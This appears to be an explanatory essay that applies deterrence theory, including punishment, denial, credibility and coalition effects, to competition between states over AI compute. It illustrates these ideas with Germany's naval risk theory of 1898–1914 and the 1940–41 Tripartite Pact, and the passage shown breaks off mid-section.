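# Deterrence in AI races: threats to compute and capability, and the alliances behind them

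## How a threatened cost deters, and where allies enter

Deterrence means keeping someone from an act by making them expect to lose more from it than they would gain. Governments practised it long before anyone wrote a theory of it. Much of the theory dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when American strategists were trying to work out what nuclear weapons could achieve if no sane government would want to use them. The same reasoning now appears in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). States and companies are competing to build more capable systems, and some fear that a rival will gain an irreversible lead or lose control of what it builds. A threat might restrain such a rival when no treaty does.

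Few states can carry out every such threat alone. A government that wants to cut off a rival's chips may need the countries that make the chips, and those that make the chipmaking machines, to stop selling too. A threat's coalition is the states or firms whose cooperation it needs, whether or not a treaty binds them. Coalitions change as members tire of the burden, fall out with the leader or come to value the rival as a customer. How much these changes matter depends on how the threat works, and some threats need no coalition.

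### What a rival in an AI race can lose

Developers train and run AI systems on compute, which consists of specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Compute is easier to threaten than most of what goes into an AI system. An embargo can't stop someone from leaving a laboratory with a good idea for a training method, but advanced chips depend on a supply chain in which some steps have very few suppliers. Such a step is called a chokepoint if it is also hard to replace.

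*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips with uranium in the nuclear era, when states that had secured the material could enforce rules and limit the spread of weapons. It describes Taiwan as central to the production of AI chips. The largest data centres are industrial sites that need a lot of electricity and cooling, so a rival with satellites has a fair chance of finding them, and their owners can't move them in a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues list possible attacks that range from covert cyber operations to strikes on the buildings.

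A capability threat concerns what the rival hopes to build, and generally takes the form "if you race, I will race or sabotage". A state might hold back from sprinting because it expects its rival to respond by sprinting just as fast, which would leave both in more danger and neither in the lead. The threat of sabotage is the core of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable the projects behind them.

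### Punishment, denial and compellence

Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty after the act, while deterrence by denial makes the act look likely to fail. A government that wants to keep a rival from training a system above a certain size can threaten to stop chip exports if the rival goes ahead, which is punishment. Or it can keep the rival so short of chips in advance that the attempt looks hopeless, which is denial. In AI races, the same action often does both. Wrecking a training run makes the attempt fail and also wastes the rival's money and time. If a rival speeds up its development and the other side does too, the rival has spent the extra resources without gaining a lead.

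The economist Thomas Schelling drew a related distinction between brute force and coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Brute force overcomes an opponent's strength, as when an army seizes a town, while coercion works on what the opponent wants and fears, and succeeds best when the force is held in reserve. A government that uses prison only to keep criminals off the streets measures success by how many it locks up, but one that uses prison to frighten people measures success by how few it has to lock up. A chip embargo can also serve either purpose. If the aim is to leave the rival with fewer chips, every chip withheld is a success, but if the aim is to influence what the rival does with its chips, the embargo works best as a threat that never has to be carried out.

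Compellence is the use of a threat to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. Schelling coined the word in *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, and explained it with cars. A driver who parks across a road deters others just by staying there, since any oncoming driver must decide whether to collide. To make the parked driver move, someone has to drive at the car fast enough that only the parked driver can prevent the crash. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but compellence needs a deadline, or the target can always put off complying. It also raises the question of how far the target has to retreat. Often the punisher has to start the punishment and be able to sustain it until the target gives in. This is hard on coalitions, because a supplier loses nothing today by promising to join an embargo but loses sales every month while taking part in one.

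Schelling describes a supply threat that worked. In June 1945 French troops under Charles de Gaulle had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and they announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman instead told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more supplies until it withdrew. The army depended entirely on American supplies, and it withdrew. This was compellence, which is harder than deterrence, but it was about as simple as a supply threat can be, since Truman did not need another supplier's cooperation. Schelling thought this sort of pressure was safe to use because it builds up slowly and doesn't hurt enough on any single day to provoke a fight.

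Promises, like threats, can deter or compel. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* give the example of North Korea's nuclear programme, where outsiders could threaten to cut off aid or strike the power plants, or could offer investment and new plants in return for dismantling the programme. According to the notes, threats work best for deterrence in practice and promises for compellence.

### Why a target believes a threat

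Credibility is the target's belief that the threatener will carry out the threat. It is hard to come by, because punishing usually costs the punisher something too. Once the rival has gone ahead with the forbidden act, the threat has already failed, and carrying it out may only add a second loss to the first. Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, put this as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept or punish. He offered the threatener four techniques:

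- bind himself so that he has no choice left;
- put up a forfeit that he will lose if he backs down;
- leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be;
- appear irrational, or, like Hitler, be irrational.

Schelling develops the first technique most fully. He observes that nobody doubts a country will defend its own territory, but a threat to fight for someone else's has to be made credible, largely by giving up options. For example, Chiang Kai-shek moved a large part of his best troops to Quemoy, an island he could not easily evacuate under fire. If the Chinese Communists attacked, those troops would have to fight and the United States would probably have to help them. Export law might commit the members of an embargo coalition in a similar way, because a government that has written the penalty into a statute has to repeal the statute publicly before it can let a violation pass.

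A threat also needs a red line, the act that is said to trigger the response, and a determined target will look for ways to approach it gradually. Schelling writes that a child told not to go in the water will sit on the bank with his feet in, then stand up, then wade, with no single step big enough to punish. AI development seems well suited to this tactic, since developers can enlarge a training run a little at a time.

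Worse, the punisher may not see the line being crossed. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point makes this its first objection to comparing superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) with the atomic bomb. British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe it. Probably nothing comparable could detect an AI breakthrough. A satellite picture can show that a data centre exists, but not what the machines inside have learned to do. A threat tied to the size of a site is therefore easier to apply than one tied to the ability of a system, though people fear the ability.

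### The basic condition

A little algebra shows how much belief a threat needs. Take a challenger who is considering a forbidden act. If nobody punishes it, the challenger gains G. If somebody does, it ends up worse off by L than if it had held back. Call the chance of punishment p, as the challenger sees it, and count holding back as zero. The expected value of going ahead is then

(1 − p) × G − p × L

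and the challenger holds back when this is below zero. Rearranging gives the condition for deterrence:

p > G / (G + L)

With G = 20 and L = 60, the threshold is 20/80, or 0.25. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what a lead in AI is worth to a government or what losing its data centres would cost it. They do bring out two features of the condition. Punishment need not be likely in order to deter, provided it hurts enough. And the threshold rises with the prize: a challenger who expects to gain 180 from winning the race, with L still at 60, will hold back only if p is above 0.75. People who believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist, are in effect saying that G is enormous. (They may also think that L is enormous, for the states left behind as well as for the one that tries and fails.)

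In this formula, p is the probability that the punishment is carried out, which includes the chance of detecting the act. If a government is certain to retaliate against any violation it detects but detects only one in five, p is 0.2, which falls short of 0.25.

### Sparing those who comply

The discussion so far has assumed that the challenger is safe as long as it complies. Schelling insists that this assurance is half of any threat. The pain has to depend on what the victim does, and the victim has to believe that complying will avert it; otherwise he has no reason to give way. "One more step and I shoot" implies that the man who stops won't be shot. For the same reason, coercion needs some overlap of interests, because if hurting the opponent were itself the goal, there would be nothing to bargain about.

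The formula can take this in. Let r be the chance that the challenger suffers the same loss L even though it holds back. Holding back is now worth −r × L instead of zero, and the condition becomes

p > (G + r × L) / (G + L)

With the same G and L, an r of 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.325. If punishment is as likely after good behaviour as after bad, no threat deters, however severe. A government that expects to lose its chip supply whatever it does has strong reason to stockpile chips and speed up its AI development.

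*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) studied the nuclear version of this problem. Ellsberg asked how probable an American attack would have to look before the Soviet Union preferred to attack first. He called this threshold the critical risk. It works in the opposite direction from p, because the Soviet Union waits when its fear of attack is *below* the threshold. The formula uses only the values the Soviet Union places on three outcomes: no war, striking first and being struck first.

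critical risk = (no war − striking first) / (no war − being struck first)

With invented values of 100, 40 and 0, the critical risk is 0.6, so the Soviet Union would wait unless it thought the chance of an American attack was above 60 percent.

Ellsberg applied this to a plan to station slow, unprotected American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy such missiles in a surprise attack, so they would add little to the punishment for striking first, but they would add a great deal to the damage from an American first strike. In the invented numbers, the Soviet payoff for striking first might fall from 40 to 38, and the payoff for being struck first from 0 to −60. The critical risk drops to 62/160, or about 0.39. The Soviet Union would also have more reason to expect an attack, because the United States would have more to gain from one. Missiles meant to strengthen the threat could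 thus have made war more likely. The same worry applies to any means of sabotage in an AI race that would work much better as a surprise than as a response.

### Risk as a threat

Some threats are not credible, however hard a government tries to commit itself to them, because carrying them out would be suicidal. Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". The government enters a confrontation, or starts something that may get out of hand, without claiming that it would choose catastrophe. This creates a risk that neither side will be able to stop, which the rival can take seriously even if it dismisses a deliberate attack as a bluff. If the challenger would gain 20 by succeeding and lose 980 in a catastrophe, it breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is 20/(20 + 980), or two per cent, and any higher chance deters it.

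In his speech on Cuba of 22 October 1962, President Kennedy made a threat that was hard to take literally but also hard to ignore. He declared that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack, requiring "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". This was at odds with his administration's doctrine of proportionate response. But Schelling argued that even a promise of restraint would not have removed the danger. A single warhead exploding in North America could still have set off general war, because even a responsible government cannot guarantee its own moderation.

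Later scholars have questioned how much of the risk lies outside anyone's control. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose objections appear in RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, warned that talk of impersonal forces spiralling out of control comforts politicians who want to escape responsibility for their decisions. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott 2023) counts both accidents and self-control among the sources of risk, which brings leaders' own choices back in. If leaders can still choose late in a crisis, a rival who understands this will judge the risk to be lower than the threatener would like. The disagreement matters for sabotage in an AI race, where an attack on a nuclear power's data centres would be frightening partly because nobody could be sure where the reprisals would end. The attacker's allies would share that danger and may be unwilling to accept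 it.

### Three ways a coalition enters

The cooperation of others can affect p in two quite different ways, and it can affect L as well.

Start with an embargo that every supplier has to join. If one goes on selling, the rival buys there and the penalty disappears. Suppose there are three suppliers, each with a 0.8 chance of taking part, and a leading state with a 0.6 chance of going through with the embargo when the time comes. Then

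p = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.31

which is above the threshold of 0.25, so the threat deters. If one supplier's chance falls to 0.5, p drops to 0.19 and the threat no longer deters. Nothing has changed in the leader's resolve or in the other two suppliers. To make up for the doubtful one, the leader would have to raise its own resolve from 0.6 to about 0.78, or find a penalty of about 84 instead of 60. The heavier penalty may well cost the suppliers more too, and make them less willing.

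*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) describes the general pattern for public goods, which are benefits that a whole group shares. Under its weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its least generous member provides, so each member has a veto. An embargo with uncertain members is, if anything, more fragile, because the chance that all of them join is lower than the chance that the weakest does. Adding a fourth supplier as reliable as the first three would lower p further, to just under 0.25. This is why a chokepoint with one or two suppliers is so valuable to anyone who wants to threaten an embargo.

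Hirshleifer's best-shot rule covers the opposite case, in which the largest single contribution settles the matter. Any one state can act alone, and one is enough. If three states could each disable the rival's project, and each has an independent chance of 0.8 of doing so, the rival escapes only when all three fail to act:

p = 1 − (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.99

If two of the three states dropped out, p would still be 0.8, far above what deterrence needs, so such a threat hardly depends on the coalition. But the coalition weakens the assurance that a rival who keeps to the rules won't be attacked, because no state can promise safety on behalf of the others. If each of the three had a 0.05 chance of attacking a rival who had kept to the rules, the rival would face a 0.14 chance of being attacked.

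Both calculations assume that the members decide independently, but real allies seldom do, because they watch each other and answer to the same leader. If the three suppliers always moved together, the chance that all of them join the embargo would be 0.8 instead of 0.51, and p would be 0.48. If instead one supplier at a time dropped out to pick up the sales the others had given up, the chance could be as low as 0.4 and p would be 0.24, just too low to deter. Where any one state can act alone, moving together lowers p from 0.99 to 0.8, because three states that always make the same choice are no better than one.

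Finally, other states can change L, because how much a punishment hurts the challenger depends partly on who is ready to exploit the damage. Suppose the challenger would lose 20 directly from a fight and another 40 to neighbours exploiting its weakness, which gives the L of 60 used so far. If the challenger settles its quarrels with those neighbours, L falls to 20 and the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.5. A p of 0.31 then no longer deters, although every member of the punishing coalition is as willing as before. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz based his naval plans on the threat from such neighbours. His risk theory held that a weaker fleet deters a stronger one if fighting it would leave the stronger fleet exposed to third powers. Ellsberg noticed that outsiders can also change the value of staying at peace. He listed shifts in alliances and rivalries with third parties among the events that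 could weaken deterrence of the Soviet Union, because a state whose peacetime position is getting worse gives up less by going to war.

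## Germany's risk fleet, 1898–1914

Between 1898 and 1914 Germany built the second-largest navy in the world, mainly to influence Britain, which it did not expect to beat at sea. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Navy Office from 1897 to 1916, wanted a battle fleet that would make Britain avoid war and treat Germany as an equal. His risk theory also relied on two third powers, France and Russia, but needed them only to stay hostile to Britain, their traditional rival. They had promised Germany nothing and may not have known they were part of the plan.

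### Why a weaker fleet might deter

In April 1897 Kaiser Wilhelm II told his naval staff to plan a fleet half the size of the combined navies of France and Russia, then the expected enemies. Two months later Tirpitz persuaded him to measure the fleet against Britain instead. In a memorandum that summer, Tirpitz treated war with Britain as the worst case, so that a fleet built for it would serve against anyone else. He also called Britain the opponent against which Germany most urgently needed some sea power as a "political power factor".

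Tirpitz saw little use in raiding British merchant ships. He had already explained why in *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, a letter to Admiral von Stosch of February 1896. Germany had no ports abroad, while the British had ports and coal everywhere and would soon cut off and capture any German cruiser overseas. Everything therefore depended on battleships in the North Sea, between the island of Heligoland and the Thames.

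The public version appeared in a memorandum explaining the Navy Law of 1900. *The German Fleet* (Hurd, 1915) prints long extracts in English, though Hurd was a British journalist writing in wartime and his commentary is hostile. According to the memorandum, Germany needed a fleet so strong that a war would endanger even the greatest sea power's "position in the world". The fleet did not have to equal that power's, because a great naval power could not, as a rule, concentrate all its ships against Germany. Even if it did so and won, it would lose so many ships that the rest could no longer secure its position.

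Both reasons depended on France and Russia, though the extracts name neither Britain nor the countries that would profit from its weakness. Britain kept battleships in the Mediterranean and off China largely because of France and Russia, and they were the powers best placed to exploit a British loss. In the basic condition for deterrence, they raised L, the damage a challenger would suffer.

Tirpitz's officials also had a version of the argument that needed no third power. *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), a draft memo from his budget department in the online archive German History in Documents and Images (GHDI), argues that Britain had no army fit to protect the country if the home fleet were defeated, so a German fleet able to take on the home fleet would make Germany safe from attack. This is a threat of invasion, and it requires much more of the German navy than a strategy that relies on France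 and Russia, because the fleet must have a real chance of winning the battle, not just of sinking enough ships before it loses.

### Ships and ratios

Tirpitz's laws fixed the fleet's size and the age at which each ship had to be replaced, so the Reichstag, the German parliament, could no longer refuse him ships from year to year.

| Law | What it provided |
|---|---|
| 1898 | 19 battleships, 12 of which already existed |
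| 1900 | 38 battleships: two flagships, four squadrons of eight and a reserve of four |
| 1906 | Six more large cruisers, along with money for bigger battleships |
| 1908 | Replacement of battleships after 20 years instead of 25, which meant four new large ships a year until 1912 |
| 1912 | Three squadrons kept fully manned instead of two, and a few extra ships |

The budget department calculated that the 1898 law gave Germany a battle fleet one-third as strong as Britain's, and that the new law would raise this to two-thirds. The draft that GHDI prints also gives reasons why Britain would not simply build more ships. The British fleet was so large that replacing its old ships by 1920 would take nearly three times the tonnage of the whole German fleet under the 1898 law. Britain also had trouble recruiting sailors. According to the draft, Germany would keep two-thirds of its battle fleet's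 tonnage in service while Britain kept only half, and better training would make up for Germany's smaller numbers.

Over the next few years Tirpitz settled on building three large ships a year. With each ship lasting 20 years, that would produce a standing fleet of 60. He seems to have assumed that Britain could not or would not go much beyond 90, which would make the German fleet about two-thirds the size of the British one.

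The two-thirds ratio was hard to reconcile with Tirpitz's own earlier views. In an 1894 staff memorandum on tactics and strategy, he had written that an attacking fleet needed to be at least one-third stronger than its opponent, which meant 80 British ships against 60 German ones. A British fleet of 90 would have been 50% stronger than the German one, well above what he thought necessary for victory. The risk theory allowed for a German defeat, but in the same memorandum he had also seen little prospect of the weaker side achieving anything by staying on the defensive. Some historians conclude that he secretly wanted a fleet as large as Britain's. In 1905 he did write of possibly moving on to an "offensive fleet" one day, though he thought it would be irresponsible to say so in public.

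### A worked example

Suppose Britain has 60 battleships, and its old rivals France and Russia together have 35. If Britain defeats Germany in a war but loses 30 battleships, France and Russia will outnumber it 35 to 30. If Britain expects this, it has good reason to avoid the war.

More generally, let B be the number of British battleships, D the number lost in beating Germany, and T the number that belong to third powers hostile to Britain. Victory leaves Britain inferior when

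B − D < T, or D > B − T

With B at 60 and T at 35, any loss above 25 leaves B below T. If France and Russia become Britain's friends, T falls to zero. Britain still loses 30 ships, but the loss no longer exposes it to another power, even though the German fleet is as strong as before and its sailors are just as willing to fight.

T can also fall in stages. If France has 22 of the 35 ships and Russia 13, the required loss changes as follows:

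| Powers hostile to Britain | T | British loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| France and Russia | 35 | more than 25 |
| Russia only | 13 | more than 47 |
| Russia only, after another country has sunk eight of its ships | 5 | more than 55 |
| Neither | 0 | no loss is enough |

These figures are invented, but the real ones were, if anything, more favorable to Tirpitz's argument. Before the first Navy Law, according to Hurd's table, Britain had 54 battleships, France 29 and Russia 15. Britain had ten more than the other two combined, so losing eleven would have left it with fewer than they had. Among first-class battleships the margin was nine. Since 1889 Britain had deliberately followed a "two-power standard", under which its navy had to match the next two navies combined. A fleet built to that standard has few ships to spare for a fight with a third navy.

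### The danger zone

Tirpitz recognised from the start that his fleet would take almost two decades to build, and that for much of that time it would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to deter it. If Germany had only 20 battleships and Britain could destroy them for a loss of eight, Britain would keep 52, comfortably more than 35. If Britain waited until Germany had 40, it might lose 30 in winning the same victory. A British government that thought war likely would therefore do better to attack early. Germans called this period of weakness the danger zone, and they feared a "Copenhagen", after the port where the British had seized the Danish fleet in 1807 to keep it from Napoleon.

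Tirpitz responded by expanding the fleet in steps and keeping quiet about his plans. In 1905 he considered asking for the whole fleet of 50 to 60 battleships at once, but decided that the announcement alone might force Britain to strike. Other officers were less discreet. Hurd quotes Admiral von der Goltz, a former head of the navy's staff, as saying at about the time of the 1900 law that war with England was by no means improbable, and that fast mobilisation could give Germany a brief superiority in home waters. Because German admirals also discussed how they might win, it was harder for Britain to accept the fleet as a threat meant only to stop an attack.

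In *England and the German Fleet*, from his memoirs, Tirpitz (1920) writes that the danger was greatest in 1904 and 1905. Admiral Fisher, the new head of the Royal Navy, was concentrating ships against Germany. In February 1905 Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty, said in a speech that the navy could strike before the other side had read in the papers that war had been declared. Tirpitz believed war would have carried no risk for Britain at that time. When the Kaiser and the Navy League, a lobby group, pressed him for a much bigger building programme, he refused and offered to resign.

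Fisher suggested a preventive attack to King Edward VII, who rejected it, and it never became government policy. Britain had less drastic ways to reduce the danger.

### How Britain lost its enemies

Tirpitz and Bernhard von Bülow, the foreign secretary and later chancellor, expected Britain to come to terms with Germany once the fleet was strong enough, and perhaps to join its alliance. They did not expect Britain to settle with France and Russia, as it did within seven years of the 1900 law.

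The first change was in East Asia. Under the Anglo-Japanese alliance of January 1902, each partner would stay neutral if the other fought one power and join in if it fought two. Britain could now rely more on the Japanese navy to watch Russia in the Pacific. The Anglo-French entente of April 1904 then settled colonial quarrels. France accepted Britain's position in Egypt, and Britain gave France a free hand in Morocco. Neither side promised to fight for the other, but a French attack on a weakened Britain was already much less likely.

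By the end of the Battle of Tsushima in May 1905, Japan had destroyed most of the Russian fleet, and Russia was no longer a serious naval opponent for Britain. Neither Britain nor Germany caused this change, which corresponds to the third row of the table. The Anglo-Russian convention of August 1907 also removed much of the hostility between the two countries by settling disputes over Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet.

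These agreements also undermined the first reason given in the 1900 memorandum, that a great naval power could not concentrate its ships. From the end of 1904 Fisher brought four battleships home from the Mediterranean and five from China. The Channel Fleet grew to 17 battleships, and another eight at Gibraltar could steam north. Germany had counted on facing only part of the Royal Navy in the North Sea, but now it might have to face most of it.

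By 1907 little remained of the premise of the risk theory, but Germany went on building ships for years. Putting the programme into law had protected it from a reluctant parliament, and now also made it harder to reconsider. In 1908 Bülow, by then chancellor, began to doubt that Germany could afford both the largest army and the second-largest navy in Europe. The ambassador in London, Count Metternich, reported that the ships were turning Britain against Germany. Tirpitz replied that the real cause was commercial rivalry, and that Germany had already spent too much to stop.

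### The dreadnought race

Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in February 1906. The ship carried ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships had four heavy guns and many smaller ones. Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the new type made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's large stock, and so gave Germany a chance to catch up. It also made the race more expensive. Tirpitz thought the Admiralty had chosen the design partly because ships that size could not fit through the canal linking Germany's Baltic and North Sea ports. Germany widened the canal and built its own dreadnoughts.

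The budget department was wrong about Britain's ability to respond, although Britain was slow to do so at first. In December 1907 the Admiralty proposed to begin only one dreadnought and one armoured cruiser in the coming year. Hurd's table of building programmes shows Britain laying down two battleships in 1908–09 and Germany four. The German law of 1908 then caused a public scare in Britain, and in 1909–10 Britain laid down eight battleships while Germany again laid down four.

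Yet Germany came close to its ratio in new ships. From 1897 to 1905 it laid down 18 battleships to Britain's 27, exactly two-thirds. In the dreadnought programmes up to 1914–15 the figures were 28 and 43, or 65 per cent. Britain's lead was bigger with older ships and cruisers included, and by 1914 the German navy as a whole was about 40 per cent smaller than the Royal Navy, but Tirpitz still got most of the ships he had said he needed. If the risk theory had depended only on the strength of the German fleet, Britain should have grown more cautious.

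In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, Germany sent a gunboat to the port of Agadir to press France for concessions. David Lloyd George, the British chancellor of the exchequer, publicly warned that Britain would not stand aside, and Germany backed down. Alfred von Tirpitz, the German navy secretary, blamed the foreign ministry for mishandling the crisis and asked for another law to expand the fleet.

Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin in February 1912 to persuade Germany to slow its naval building. In return, Germany wanted Britain to promise to stay neutral if Germany became involved in a war on the continent. Britain offered only to take no part in an unprovoked attack on Germany, and the talks failed. Tirpitz says in his memoirs that his government cut his request for three extra ships to two, a trivial number over 20 years. But the British also had to consider the crews.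 Hurd writes that under the new law, Germany would keep nearly four-fifths of its ships in northern waters ready for war.

Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in exchange for fewer German ships. That promise would have hurt Britain's standing with France and Russia. It might have left Britain alone again, with its old rivals resentful and a strong German fleet across the North Sea. The risk theory could work under those conditions, so Britain had reason to refuse.

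### France guards the Mediterranean

In 1912 Winston Churchill, head of the Admiralty, withdrew battleships from the Mediterranean to strengthen the fleet facing Germany. France moved its Atlantic battleships from Brest to Toulon, on the Mediterranean coast. In letters exchanged that November, the British and French governments agreed to consult if either feared an attack, and stated that where they stationed their fleets did not oblige either to fight.

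Britain still found it hard to abandon the arrangement, because the French navy was now protecting British interests in the Mediterranean and France's northern coast had little protection except the Royal Navy. On 2 August 1914 the British cabinet promised to defend that coast if the German fleet attacked it. Germany's invasion of Belgium did more to bring Britain into the war two days later, but the naval commitment to France, which the German fleet had helped to create, was another reason for joining.

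Once the war began, the fleet could do little of the damage the theory relied on. Tirpitz had expected the British to blockade the German ports from close by, within reach of German battleships, mines and torpedo boats. The Admiralty gave up that idea before the war. In 1914 it instead closed the Channel and the gap between Scotland and Norway, and kept its main fleet far to the north. To break this distant blockade, the Germans would have had to attack a stronger fleet a long way from home. In the terms of the example, D fell close to zero, because Britain no longer had to risk the battle in which it was supposed to lose 30 ships. The two fleets fought only one major battle, at Jutland in 1916, and the blockade continued afterwards.

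This should not have come as a surprise. Leo von Caprivi, then chancellor, had told the Reichstag in 1893 that a western sea power would probably close the entrances to the North Sea and ignore the German coast. In his notes for a meeting with the Kaiser in June 1897, Tirpitz described how France could cut off most of Germany's imports in the Channel and north of Britain while the German fleet waited at home, but added that this was not his business. The 1900 memorandum listed the Channel and the waters off the north of Scotland among the places where enemy cruisers could stop German trade. So the fleet might well have failed in war even if France and Russia had still been hostile to Britain. That does not settle whether it could have deterred Britain before the war, since the Admiralty planned a close blockade for much of that time.

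Tirpitz, writing after Germany's defeat and with a reputation to defend, denied that the policy had failed. He argued that war with Germany became less attractive to Britain with every year of German naval building, and that the two countries were on better terms in 1914 than in 1896, when Germany had hardly any navy. They had drafted a colonial agreement shortly before the war. But by then Germany was putting more of its money into the army, and Britain was confident of keeping its lead at sea. Relations may have improved more because the naval race had ended than because of the threat from the German fleet.

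### Did the fleet cause the realignment?

Britain's enemies of 1900 had become its partners by 1907, and historians disagree about how much the German fleet contributed to the change.

The older view is that Tirpitz destroyed his own premise. A large fleet a day's sailing from the British coast was too dangerous for Britain to ignore, so it made peace with its other rivals in order to bring its ships home. There is good documentary evidence for this view. In November 1901 Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, warned that the new fleet would put Germany in a commanding position if Britain ever found itself at war with France and Russia. In October 1902 he told the cabinet that the fleet's design showed it was meant for a conflict with Britain, since armies would decide any German war with France and Russia. By 1906 Fisher was calling Germany the "only probable enemy". In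 *Perceptions of German Foreign Policy in England*, a Foreign Office memorandum, Crowe (1907) argued that Britain's survival as an independent state depended on its superiority at sea.

In his risk theory, Tirpitz expected France and Russia to profit from a war between Britain and Germany. In 1901 Selborne warned of the reverse, that Germany would profit from a war between Britain and those two. In either case, having all three against it was too dangerous for Britain. The German fleet gave Britain a strong reason to settle with at least one of them, but that could have been Germany, and the two governments did discuss an alliance between 1898 and 1901. Supporters of the older view therefore also have to explain why Britain chose France and Russia. They usually answer that a fleet built to frighten Britain made Germany the least attractive partner.

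Revisionists point out that none of the agreements mentions the German navy. The alliance with Japan was about China and Korea, the entente about Egypt and Morocco, and the convention with Russia about Central Asia. Keith Wilson and Keith Neilson, two historians of British policy towards Russia, hold that Britain mainly wanted to protect its empire at a price it could afford. The Boer War of 1899–1902 had been expensive, Russian railways were getting closer to India, and only a very large army could have defended the Indian frontier. Russia could do Britain more harm in Asia than Germany could, so it made sense to come to terms with Russia. The naval historians Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert similarly trace Fisher's reforms to tight budgets and to the threat that French and Russian cruisers posed to British trade. In reply, Matthew Seligmann cites the Admiralty's plans for protecting merchant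 ships, which show concern about Germany from 1901.

Tirpitz's account supports the revisionists. He says the British did not take his fleet seriously until they saw it at Kiel in the summer of 1904. If so, it can hardly have caused Britain's alliance with Japan in 1902 or its entente with France in April 1904. But he wanted to show that Britain had set out to encircle Germany before there was a fleet to fear, and Selborne's papers contradict him. They show that at least one senior minister was worried about the fleet well before 1904, but not that the same worry drove the diplomats who negotiated with Japan and France. The Admiralty's modest plans at the end of 1907 also support the revisionists, because a government in a panic about Germany would hardly have proposed to slow its shipbuilding.

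The best explanation differs by year. The imperial explanation fits 1902 and 1904 best, with the fleet as an additional reason. It is also strong for the 1907 convention, although by then the Moroccan crisis of 1905–06 had made Britain and France wary of Germany, and Britain had more reason to want Russia on its side. For 1912, the older view is hard to reject, because Britain took battleships out of the Mediterranean to use against Germany and relied on France to fill the gap. Even if the German fleet did not start the realignment, it probably made it harder to reverse.

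The two accounts have different implications for threats that depend on third parties. On the older view, Germany partly controlled T, because each new battleship raised the damage Germany could do but also gave Britain a reason to reduce the number of its enemies. A smaller fleet, or one that Britain could more easily have believed was defensive, might have deterred better. On the revisionist view, T depended mostly on Persia, Egypt, Manchuria and the cost of defending India. Even if Tirpitz had built fewer ships and used milder language, France and Russia might still have lost interest in exploiting a British defeat. In that case, moderation would have wasted less money but would not have preserved the threat.

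## The Tripartite Pact and the oil embargo on Japan, 1940–1941

In September 1940 Germany again tried to restrain a stronger sea power, this time the United States, by making it fear a second enemy. Unlike in the earlier case, Germany had a treaty with the second enemy, Japan. Under the Tripartite Pact, Germany, Italy and Japan threatened the United States with war in both the Atlantic and the Pacific if it joined the fighting in either Europe or Asia. Ten months later the United States, Britain and the Dutch authorities in Asia cut off Japan's oil, partly to stop it from expanding further. Both threats failed in December 1941, when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Germany declared war on the United States four days later.

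### A treaty aimed at the United States

The key promise was in Article 3, which Department of State Bulletin's *Statement by the Secretary of State, September 27, 1940* (1940) reprints in translation. The three countries would help one another "with all political, economic and military means" if a power not yet involved in the European war or in Japan's war with China attacked one of them. The only great powers that fitted that description were the United States and the Soviet Union, and Article 5 excluded the Soviet Union by leaving relations with it as they were. The day before the signing, the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, had his embassy in Moscow explain that the alliance was directed "exclusively against American warmongers", who would see that entering the war automatically meant fighting three great powers. His telegram is in *Analytical List of Documents*, a collection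 of German diplomatic papers.

Article 3, however, covered only an attack on one of the three, not American help to their enemies. The United States could therefore increase its involvement by degrees, like the child in Schelling's example who wades into the water. In March 1941 Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act, which let President Roosevelt supply arms to Britain and soon to China, and in April he extended American naval patrols in the Atlantic.

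Germany had wanted such a treaty for some time. Tajima, in *Tripartite Pact between Japan, Germany and Italy*, traces the idea to negotiations in 1938 and 1939, when Ribbentrop told the Japanese ambassador that its main purpose was to keep the United States out of Europe. The talks collapsed because the Japanese army, navy and foreign ministry all refused to make an enemy of the United States. Japan became more willing to take that risk after Germany defeated France in June 1940, which left French Indochina and the Dutch East Indies looking undefended. Hitler thought Britain was fighting on only because it hoped for Russian and American help. He told his commanders in July that if Russia fell, Japan would be free to keep the United States busy in the Pacific, and Britain would lose hope of help from either country.

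### The invitation to Moscow

Some Japanese officials doubted that three countries were enough. A foreign ministry memorandum of July 1939 had proposed an alliance that included the Soviet Union, and in October 1940 the ministry adopted this as a goal. Ribbentrop said at the Nuremberg trials that he had also hoped to turn the three-power pact into a four-power pact (Rossi, 1949, *The Russo-German Alliance*). A friendly Soviet Union would have allowed Germany and Japan to turn more of their forces against Britain and the United States. Germany's only remaining economic connection with Japan also ran across Russia, as a German foreign office official noted in September 1940.

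Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, came to Berlin on 12 November. Ribbentrop proposed that Germany expand in central Africa, Italy in north and north-east Africa, Japan to the south of its home islands and the Soviet Union towards the Indian Ocean. The German draft required the Soviet Union to stay out of any combination against the other three and to help them economically, but not to fight the United States.

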